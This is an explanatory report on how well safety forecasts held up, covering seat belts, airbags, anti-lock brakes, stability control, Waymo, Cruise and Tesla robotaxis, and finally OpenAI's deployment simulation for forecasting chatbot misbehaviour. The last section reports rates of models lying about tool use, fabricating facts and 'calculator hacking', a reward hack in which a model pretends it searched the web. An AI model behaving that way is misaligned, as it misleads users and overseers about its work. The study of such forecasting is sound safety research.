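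NHTSA's 1984 forecasts for ordinary seat belts were much better. The agency estimated that lap and shoulder belts would prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among people who wore them, and Kahane reports a measured 45%. It also forecast that belt laws in every state would save another 5,920 to 7,510 lives a year if 70% of people complied. Belt use had reached 68% by December 1995, according to NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress*, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2000* estimates that belts saved 9,790 people that year. If savings are proportional to use, belts would have saved about 2,000 of those people at the old usage rate of 14%, so the increase in use saved about 7,800. That is slightly above the forecast, though the count probably includes people in light trucks. Belts had been in cars for years by 1984, so analysts had far more crashes to learn from.

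### Automatic belts

Carmakers could also meet the 1984 rule with belts that moved into place when the door closed. NHTSA was unsure how many people would leave them connected, so its forecasts ranged from 520 lives saved a year at 20% use to 7,510 at 70%. In an early survey of 19 cities, 75% of people in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts were using them. But the Rabbit's belts came with an interlock that the government had no power to require in other cars, and *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* warned in 1982 that drivers in general might disconnect theirs more often.

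Automatic lap-and-shoulder belts saved as many lives as predicted, but hardly anyone whom a manual belt would not have saved. In 1987, insurance researchers checked 253 parked cars with automatic belts and found more than 99% of the belts unbuckled, which meant that owners were using them as ordinary belts. By 1994, 69% of people in recent cars with automatic belts wore them, almost exactly the rate in NHTSA's most optimistic forecast, but the rate for manual belts was also 69%. The automatic belts prevented about 45% of deaths among people who wore them, within the 35% to 50% that NHTSA had predicted.

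### The children killed by airbags

By 15 November 1996, NHTSA had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child. It estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people by then, including 164 passengers. Passenger airbags had therefore killed about one child for every five people they saved. Most of the children were unbelted or in rear-facing infant seats, which put them close to the airbag when it inflated.

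The forecasts of lives saved made no allowance for children killed by airbags, though people had raised the danger. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* mentions fears that airbags would smother badly restrained children or throw them backwards. It concluded that these were "not significant problems", partly because the first 10,000 cars with airbags had a good record. But 10,000 cars were far too few to settle the matter. By the rule of three, even if none of them had killed a child, this would show only that airbags would kill a child in fewer than about one car in 3,300 over a similar period. In a fleet of ten million cars, that limit would still allow up to about 3,000 deaths.

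Child deaths from airbags explain little of the shortfall in lives saved. Automotive Fleet's *An estimated 15000 saved by airbags in last 20 years* puts all deaths blamed on airbags at 242, or about one for every 60 people saved. These deaths peaked at 53 in 1997.

The mistaken assumption about belts may also have contributed to these deaths. Critics blamed the government's rule, which required airbags to inflate hard enough to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an adult man in a 30 mph crash. Joan Claybrook, who developed the rule as head of NHTSA, replied that the carmakers had designed their airbags badly, according to *Around 15,000 saved by air bags in last 20 years*. Both explanations could be true. In 2000 NHTSA ordered carmakers to make future airbags less dangerous to children and small women.

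### Anti-lock brakes on the track and on the road

When a driver brakes so hard that a wheel is about to lock, an anti-lock braking system (ABS) releases and reapplies the brake many times a second so the driver can still steer. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) reports how ABS performed on NHTSA's test track. No vehicle slewed sideways in 494 straight-line emergency stops with four-wheel ABS switched on. With ABS off, vehicles slewed in 72 of 88 stops on one especially slippery surface. ABS typically shortened stops by 14% on wet roads and 5% on dry concrete, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel.

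Brake experts expected antilock brakes (ABS) to make crashes fewer and less severe, but nobody seems to have published a forecast as definite as those for airbags. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider new braking standards, including ABS. In early crash studies after that, insurance researchers compared 1992 models that had ABS with the 1991 versions that lacked it, and found little or no difference in collision claims. This was weak evidence about deaths, since most claims come from low-speed collisions.

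In a 1994 study of fatal crashes, NHTSA compared crashes that antilock brakes (ABS) might affect with crashes they should hardly affect, namely collisions between vehicles on dry roads, to allow for how much people drove the cars. Cars without ABS had 431 fatal crashes in which they ran off the road and 1,021 comparison crashes, a ratio of 0.42. Cars with ABS had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54, so fatal run-off-road crashes were 28% more common with ABS. This almost cancelled out a 24% fall in fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads and a 27% fall in fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a 28% rise in run-off-road crashes. In 1996 NHTSA shelved the idea of requiring ABS.

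Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. The table gives the change in crashes for cars with ABS.

| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet or icy roads | All severities, all roads | All severities, wet or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Hitting another vehicle, when at fault | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |

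The 1% fall in fatal crashes is indistinguishable from zero, but crashes of all kinds fell by a statistically significant 6%, so ABS did prevent many minor collisions.

### Why did more cars run off the road?

One explanation is behavioural adaptation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. The Belgian research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) reviewed the literature and concluded that such adaptation offsets the benefits of some road-safety measures. In a strong version of the theory, drivers keep their total risk constant, so a device like ABS can't reduce accidents in the long run.

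The best experimental evidence that drivers adapt to ABS comes from Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without it. Random assignment matters because cautious people may be more likely to buy ABS. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that the researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

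Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, examined whether drivers adapted to antilock brakes (ABS) on ordinary roads. They measured the speed of passing cars at four sites in Ohio and used licence plates to identify which cars had ABS. Drivers with ABS were slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers were not adapting. Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because drivers could also have adapted by paying less attention or braking later, which speed measurements can't detect.

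The crash records are a bigger problem for the theory that drivers used up all the benefit of ABS by taking more risks. If they had, total crashes should not have fallen and collisions with other vehicles should have risen, but both fell. Increased risk-taking could still explain some of the run-off-road crashes, but it would have to affect those much more than collisions with other vehicles.

Drivers may also not have known how to use the brakes. Many had learned to pump the pedal, which defeats ABS, and some lifted their foot when the pedal began to vibrate. A national telephone survey found widespread misunderstanding of ABS, even among people whose cars had it. NHTSA and the industry began a public education campaign in 1995, and the rise in fatal run-off-road crashes later shrank from 28% to 9%. In the later data, the increase was similar for old and new car designs, so better hardware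 probably didn't cause the improvement.

Drinking drivers may have been the slowest to adapt to ABS. In 1993–95, those with ABS had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996–98, the excess among drinking drivers had disappeared. Several studies from around 2000 found no significant rise in run-off-road crashes, and safety experts believed the problem was over. But those studies covered only two or three years of data, which was too little to rule out the smaller increase that Kahane and Dang later found.

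NHTSA tested several other explanations:

- Drivers might steer too sharply in a panic, and with ABS the car obeys. On the track and in a simulator some drivers did oversteer, but few of them left the road.
- ABS lengthens stops on gravel, which could make a crash worse once a car has left the road. This doesn't explain why it left.
- The brakes might have had a hidden fault. Further track tests found no systematic one.
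- Carmakers might have fitted ABS to models that were also becoming faster or sportier. But on wet and icy roads the increase appeared in four separate groups of cars, including models that had dropped ABS as standard equipment.

Kahane and Dang admit they have no convincing explanation for the remaining increase. They suspect that some drivers still don't know how to use ABS, or that even moderate steering during hard braking on a wet road can start a skid that ABS cannot stop.

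### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) can stop such a skid. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the car's actual movement, and brakes individual wheels when the two diverge. Its benefit depends less on what drivers know or do than that of ABS, because ESC can act before the driver has noticed any danger, while ABS does nothing until the driver brakes.

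NHTSA also had better evidence for ESC than it had had for airbags. Carmakers had sold ESC since 1997, so analysts could study its effect in real crashes before NHTSA required it. In 2007 they estimated that adding ESC to a vehicle with ABS cut fatal crashes by 14% for cars and 28% for light trucks, and fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% and 70%. After allowing for the 9% increase from ABS, a car with both systems would still have 30% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than a car with neither.

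The requirement covered all new cars and light trucks from September 2011. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that ESC saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015, when many older vehicles still lacked it. The number rose because more vehicles on the road had ESC. These figures don't independently test the 2007 estimate, because NHTSA calculates them from its own estimates of how well ESC works.

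## Have driverless cars been as safe as predicted?

Unlike the analysts who assessed stability control, a company that wants to remove the driver from a car has no record of real crashes to study. Until it removes the driver, that person prevents many of the crashes the car would otherwise have, so the company has to estimate their number.

Few companies have published enough data to test their estimates. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. US regulators require all driverless car companies to report their crashes but not the miles their cars drive, and only Waymo publishes its full mileage. Tesla and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, have made safety claims without publishing theirs in full.

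### Counting the crashes that a test driver prevented

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes three kinds of testing: simulation, staged scenarios on a closed course, and driving on public roads. By then Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and billions in simulation. The simulation results are only as reliable as the simulator, which Waymo checks against its road driving.

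Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, combined the two. They reported on 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and on another 65,000 miles with nobody in it. Whenever an operator had taken over, Waymo worked out what would have happened otherwise:

1. A simulator gives the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor readings from just before the takeover, and the software drives on from there.
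2. Waymo checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with another road user, who at first keeps to the path the sensors recorded.
3. If they overlap, a model of human reactions replaces the recorded path, because a real driver would probably have braked or swerved.
4. If they still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step prevents some absurd results. Suppose the software starts slowing for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. The car behind never had to brake, so if it followed its recorded path in the simulation, it would drive straight through the slower simulated Waymo.

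More than 99.9% of the takeovers would not have led to any contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, which Schwall and colleagues added to 18 real ones. The 47 contacts, about 7.7 per million miles, include very light touches, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Eight of the 47, or about 1.3 per million miles, were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated.

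These rates are the closest thing to a prediction that Waymo published, though it didn't present them as a forecast, because each simulated contact is an estimate of what the car would have hit without an operator. The estimates could be too high or too low because the model gave each human driver one fixed reaction. A real driver might have swerved in time, or might have been looking at a phone.

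The test miles were also too few to show much about severe crashes. There were none, real or simulated, but by the rule of three this shows only that the rate was below about one per 2 million miles. Human drivers in Phoenix have a serious-injury crash about once in 10 million miles.

### Replaying fatal crashes

In 2021, Waymo researchers Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and put a simulated Waymo in place of the human drivers. According to Waymo, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

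This is a good test of whether the software repeats human mistakes. Software that doesn't speed, drive drunk or run red lights should avoid most crashes that begin that way. But human drivers caused every crash in the sample, so it can't include mistakes that only a computer would make. The study also reports only the percentage of old crashes avoided, not a rate of new crashes per mile.

### What happened without a driver

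By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table compares the rates implied by the 2019 tests with the later record, in events per million miles.

| Event | Where and when | Implied by the tests | Observed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Four cities, 2021–24 | 7.7 | 7.4 | about 1 |
| Any contact | Phoenix, 2021–24 | 7.7 | at most 4.8 | at least 1.6, too high |
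| Airbag in any vehicle | Phoenix, to June 2026 | 1.3 | 0.30 | about 4, too high |
| Airbag in any vehicle | Five cities, to June 2026 | 1.3 | 0.29 | about 4.5, too high |
| Serious injury or death | Five cities, to June 2026 | below 0.5 | 0.01 | no estimate to test |

The near-perfect match in the first row is partly luck, because the tests overestimated contacts on the roads they covered and driving in a denser city offset the error. The row uses the 372 reports that Teoh and colleagues found for driverless Waymos, over about 50 million miles. In Phoenix, all companies' driverless and test cars together accounted for 136 reports, so Waymo's driverless cars had at most about 4.8 contacts per million miles there. Their rate elsewhere, mostly in San Francisco, must have been more than twice that.

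The airbag rows are a better comparison because airbag deployment is easy to define. At the implied rate, Waymo would have had about 120 crashes with an airbag deployment in Phoenix, but it had about 28. The implied rate is imprecise because it is based on only eight events, but chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in 500 times.

Most of the error came from the simulated crashes. If the later rate had applied in 2019, the test miles would have contained about 1.8 airbag crashes. There were three real ones, which is not unusual at that rate, and the simulations added five more. In four of those five, another vehicle turned or drove across the Waymo's path. Crashes at intersections made up only 12 of Waymo's 79 airbag crashes in 271 million driverless miles. Either the simulations were too pessimistic or the software became better at avoiding this kind of crash. Improvement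 is plausible, since Waymo used the takeovers to develop and test later versions, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The tests implied an airbag crash rate for the car almost exactly equal to that of human drivers in Phoenix, which is 1.32 per million miles on Waymo's later benchmark. From that rate alone, a regulator would have expected the car to be about as safe as a human driver. Waymo's actual rate in Phoenix has been 77% lower than the human rate.

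Serious injuries have been rarer still. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, or about three instead of 58. The 95% reduction falls between the 82% and 100% figures from the Chandler study. The match is loose because the Chandler crashes were all fatal and all in one suburb, but it gives no sign that the software has been causing many severe crashes of a new kind.

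The reduction in crashes has held up as the mileage has grown. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published peer-reviewed results for the first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main findings, including 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. By December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 92%. Its figures imply about three such crashes by then, the same number as at 56.7 million miles, so it seems to have had none in the more than 100 million miles between. The count may rise, because Waymo includes a crash only after obtaining a police report that confirms the injury.

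Waymo's rate of airbag crashes, however, shows no further decline. It was 0.28 per million miles up to December 2025 and about 0.31 in the next six months, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of these crashes may be hard for Waymo to prevent, since 34 of the 79 were front-to-rear collisions, and in the IIHS data other vehicles hit Waymos from behind far more often than Waymos hit them.

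### An independent count

Waymo chose the methods behind its own figures, so the IIHS study is an important check on them. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing the many duplicates and any incidents that were off public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a human was driving, they had 736 left.

Most of the reported incidents were too minor to compare with police records, because driverless car companies have to report damage as small as a scratched bumper and ordinary drivers usually don't. So the three researchers read each account and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" For driverless Waymos, they answered yes for 25 incidents and maybe for 39. Those 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers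 in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which reports to count. Counting only the 25 definite cases would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate, and counting all 372 reports would put it more than 80% above. Neither extreme is reasonable (the second compares Waymo's minor scrapes with human crashes that were reported to police), but a critic could get a different answer by sorting the reports differently. There is some evidence that the researchers sorted them sensibly, since the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and only 16% of the others.

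For some kinds of crash, the sample is too small to show whether the cars were safer than human drivers. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's much longer record includes nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark.

### Which human drivers?

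The two studies agree fairly well overall but disagree about individual cities.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower than humans | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher | 84% lower |

Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reported that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix. That is true in the IIHS figures, but in Waymo's figures the gap is widest in San Francisco and Phoenix ranks third.

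The Austin result is based on only two crashes in about 560,000 miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer airbag crashes than its benchmark.

The two studies differ widely on how dangerous human drivers are in San Francisco. In the IIHS data, they have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles there, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. Part of the gap arises because Waymo multiplies its benchmark by about 1.5 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. That adjustment explains nearly all of the difference between the two studies in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark would still be 3.6 times as high without it.

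Geography probably explains most of the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Busy streets have more crashes, so the IIHS comparison probably understates Waymo's relative safety in San Francisco. But the size of Waymo's advantage there depends on a model that Waymo researchers helped develop.

Three other objections apply to both studies:

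- The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive one. Waymo does compare its software with a model of such a driver in simulation. It can't turn this into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.
- Waymo's cars are newer than most. Swiss Re, an insurance company working with Waymo, tested this using claims from 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little.
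- Robotaxis often travel empty. Nobody was inside the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, and an empty car has fewer people in it to injure. This flatters the injury figures, but not those for airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat.

Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so their record doesn't show how safe they would be elsewhere.

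### The uncertainty about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to show a difference in deaths, and its mileage is still just short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It publishes a single count that combines fatal and serious-injury crashes.

In the IIHS data, human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over Waymo's total mileage, though this is probably too many because the human figure includes faster roads than Waymo mostly uses. Waymo has had about three crashes in its combined category, and the published totals don't show how many were fatal. If none was, the record would be strong evidence that its cars kill fewer people, since the chance of no fatal crashes at the human rate is about 0.25%. If all three were, the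 evidence would be weak, since the chance of three or fewer at the human rate is 15%.

Waymo's figures make driverless cars as a whole look safer than they have been, because Waymo is still operating and has the best record of any developer. The figures exclude programmes that have since closed, such as Uber's, in which a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Driving past school buses

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. They didn't hit anyone, so these incidents didn't affect the crash rate.

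Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, explains the fault. The software had long included a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

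Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and police issued 12 citations between then and 14 November. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before the one it was investigating. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, later asked Waymo about a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin and asking the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

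Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and recalled the software in 3,067 of them on 10 December. But school bus incidents continued, and the NTSB is investigating two in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, in which "a majority" of the incidents came after 17 November. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports the same.

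The count may sound worse than it is because it isn't adjusted for miles driven. Waymo drove roughly 17 million miles in the two months before it finished the fix, and 100 million in the first half of 2026. If NHTSA's count covers that half-year, most of the incidents would have come after the fix unless the fix had cut the rate per mile by more than about five-sixths. The filing doesn't give the total, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. The later incidents do show that the fix, which Waymo had tested before release, didn't remove the problem.

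Twelve citations for passing school buses in 17 million miles is about 0.7 per million, almost the same as Waymo's rate of injury crashes. No estimate based on collisions could have predicted the citations, and neither could the record of Waymo's first 100 million miles, because a software update introduced the fault. The update in effect made the car a modified vehicle, like the rockets whose designs changed between launches. Waymo generally combines all its software versions when it calculates crash rates, because each version alone would have too few crashes to compare. Combining them makes the average more precise, but it could also conceal a bad release for some time.

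Two more recalls in 2026 concerned dangers that the crash figures hardly reflect. According to NHTSA, cars in one recall might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and cars in the other might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it would leave out a crash on a freeway.

Other failures do result in collisions. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school, which led NHTSA to open another investigation. Teoh and colleagues describe the child's injuries as minor. Waymo's record to June 2026 has seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 expected from its benchmark.

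### Cruise

In September 2023, Cruise announced that its cars had been in 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. On 2 October, another vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

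In its November recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the software fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so the record is consistent with it. But Cruise made the estimate after the collision and had only one event to go on. Even at these rates, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would have a collision like this between once every five weeks and once a year.

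Cruise's broader claim looks doubtful given the IIHS data. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes to be definitely or possibly reportable to police. They lacked the mileage to calculate a rate, but over about 5 million miles the rate would be roughly eight crashes per million miles. That is more than three times their figure for human drivers in San Francisco and five times their figure for Waymo there.

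This doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, because the IIHS benchmark is probably too low for the dense streets where most of the cars drove. Cruise's own comparison covered only the first million of those miles, and its benchmark included minor contacts, which human drivers have often and rarely report. A car could have fewer of these than a ride-hail driver and still have a higher rate of serious crashes. Cruise also reported fewer crashes with a risk of injury, but a million miles is a short distance for measuring those.

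Estimates based on how often cars crash also fit the October collision poorly. A human driver caused the first impact, and the Cruise car's worst failure came after it had stopped. A model that ends when two vehicles touch would leave that out. Waymo's 2020 simulations ended there, and Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that the simulations did not include secondary collisions. They argued that the first impact is nearly always the worst, which is true of ordinary crashes between vehicles.

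### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's claim is the easiest to test because it is small. In July 2026, the company's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

The value of that record depends on what "notable" means:

| If "notable" means | Events expected from human drivers | Chance of none |
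|---|---|---|
| A crash that people report to police | 1.5 | 21% |
| A crash that sets off an airbag | 0.6 | 54% |
| A crash with a serious injury | 0.08 | 92% |

The table uses the IIHS rate for the first row and Waymo's human benchmarks for the others. At any of these rates, a robotaxi that drove no better than an average person could easily have had the same clean record. By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without an event shows only that the rate is below about eight per million miles, which is twice the human rate for police-reported crashes.

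The later evidence is less favourable but hard to interpret. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, examined the crash reports NHTSA had most recently released and found that the company's robotaxi crashes were increasing faster than its mileage. Motorhead also cited five interventions by remote operators as a reason to doubt that the cars drive themselves. If the count is right, the crash rate is rising. The headline's conclusion that it now exceeds the human rate requires complete mileage data and a benchmark that counts the same kinds of crash. IIHS had neither for Tesla, and its study ended in December 2024, before these reports.

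## Have forecasts of language model misbehaviour held up?

Unlike a driverless car company, a company about to release a chatbot has millions of records of what people asked the previous version. It can give the new model the same requests before release and count how often the replies go wrong. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now does this to forecast how its models will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with what the models did.

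Most language model incidents are minor compared with a plane crash. Typical examples are output that falsely says the model looked something up, and hateful text written at a user's request. These incidents happen often enough to count, so forecasts of them are more like failure rates for pumps than estimates of the chance of a reactor core melt.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

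1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of things to count.
4. Have another model grade every reply against the list, using fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
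5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The grader flagged about 25 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's simulated replies as hateful, and this rate was the forecast. After release, the rate was 39 per 100,000 conversation turns.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with user identities removed. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of vulnerable users, and the rest are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructed after those models were in use, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts test whether the method can predict misbehaviour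 before release.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The table shows nine of the 20 forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 turns.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21, too low |
| Helping or praising extremists | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5, too low |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0, too low |
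| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5, too low |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6, too low |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | about 1 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3, too high |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4, too high |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and the median error factor was about 1.5. The US Air Force's early predictions for ground electronics were much less accurate, with a median error factor of about 3.5. The best result was for lying about tools, where the rate tripled as it had in the simulation. But the other five forecasts all erred in the dangerous direction, by predicting too little misbehaviour.

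Across all three forecast releases, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

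### Did simulation beat simpler forecasts?

Those old rates are the more demanding comparison, because anyone can forecast that nothing will change. The researchers registered in advance a test of whether simulation did better than assuming no change. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. Simulation was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The "no change" forecast also had a median error factor of about 1.5, and its worst miss was a factor of about five, compared with 21 for simulation. Simulation would still have scored slightly worse without the calculator hacking category, and its forecast for fabricated facts worsened its average even more.

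Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer than the "no change" forecast in eight of those 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine. However, this comparison favours simulation, because selecting categories whose rates changed that much guarantees that the "no change" forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one.

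Someone deciding whether to release a model sees only the forecast. The simulation forecast that rates in eight categories would rise or fall from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and it got the direction right in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), it forecast a fall but the rate rose.

Simulation looks better than OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. Across nine kinds of harmful content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the older test. The researchers compared the simulated new model with a simulated old one, so any bias common to both should largely cancel out.

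Three of the older test's six misses were ties. No model had failed any of its extremism prompts, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, simulation was right in nine of ten and the older test in seven. If small changes are also counted, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. Simulation is probably the better predictor, but 13 cases are few, and the size of its lead depends on how the ties are treated.

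### When did the researchers make the forecasts?

The researchers registered two sets of forecasts, the first on 6 March 2026, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulator more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, when the model had been in use for over a month. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day. The study's main results come from the second set.

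| Forecasts | Closer than "no change" | p-value | Closer than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, with errors corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts meet the strict definition of a risk estimate made before deployment, and they didn't beat either alternative by more than chance could explain. The April forecasts were made without knowledge of the counts, but by then OpenAI's staff had had weeks to see how the model behaved in use.

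The team added the last row because it found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look worse, and a programming error had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. Both mistakes made the simulation look better by comparison. The researchers published the corrections and warn readers not to treat the final 0.047 as confirmation.

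### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web search browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

The forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2. Over 700,000 turns, that is the difference between about 12 cases and about 250, which is too large to be due to chance. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

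Williams and colleagues traced the error by running one more simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. This separates two possible causes:

- If the simulator is faithful, this extra simulation should match GPT-5.4's real rate. Any gap comes from the artificial environment, for example from tools that don't work as they do in ChatGPT.
- If people talk to GPT-5.4 as they did to GPT-5.2, the extra simulation should match the original forecast. Any gap comes from the change in conversations.

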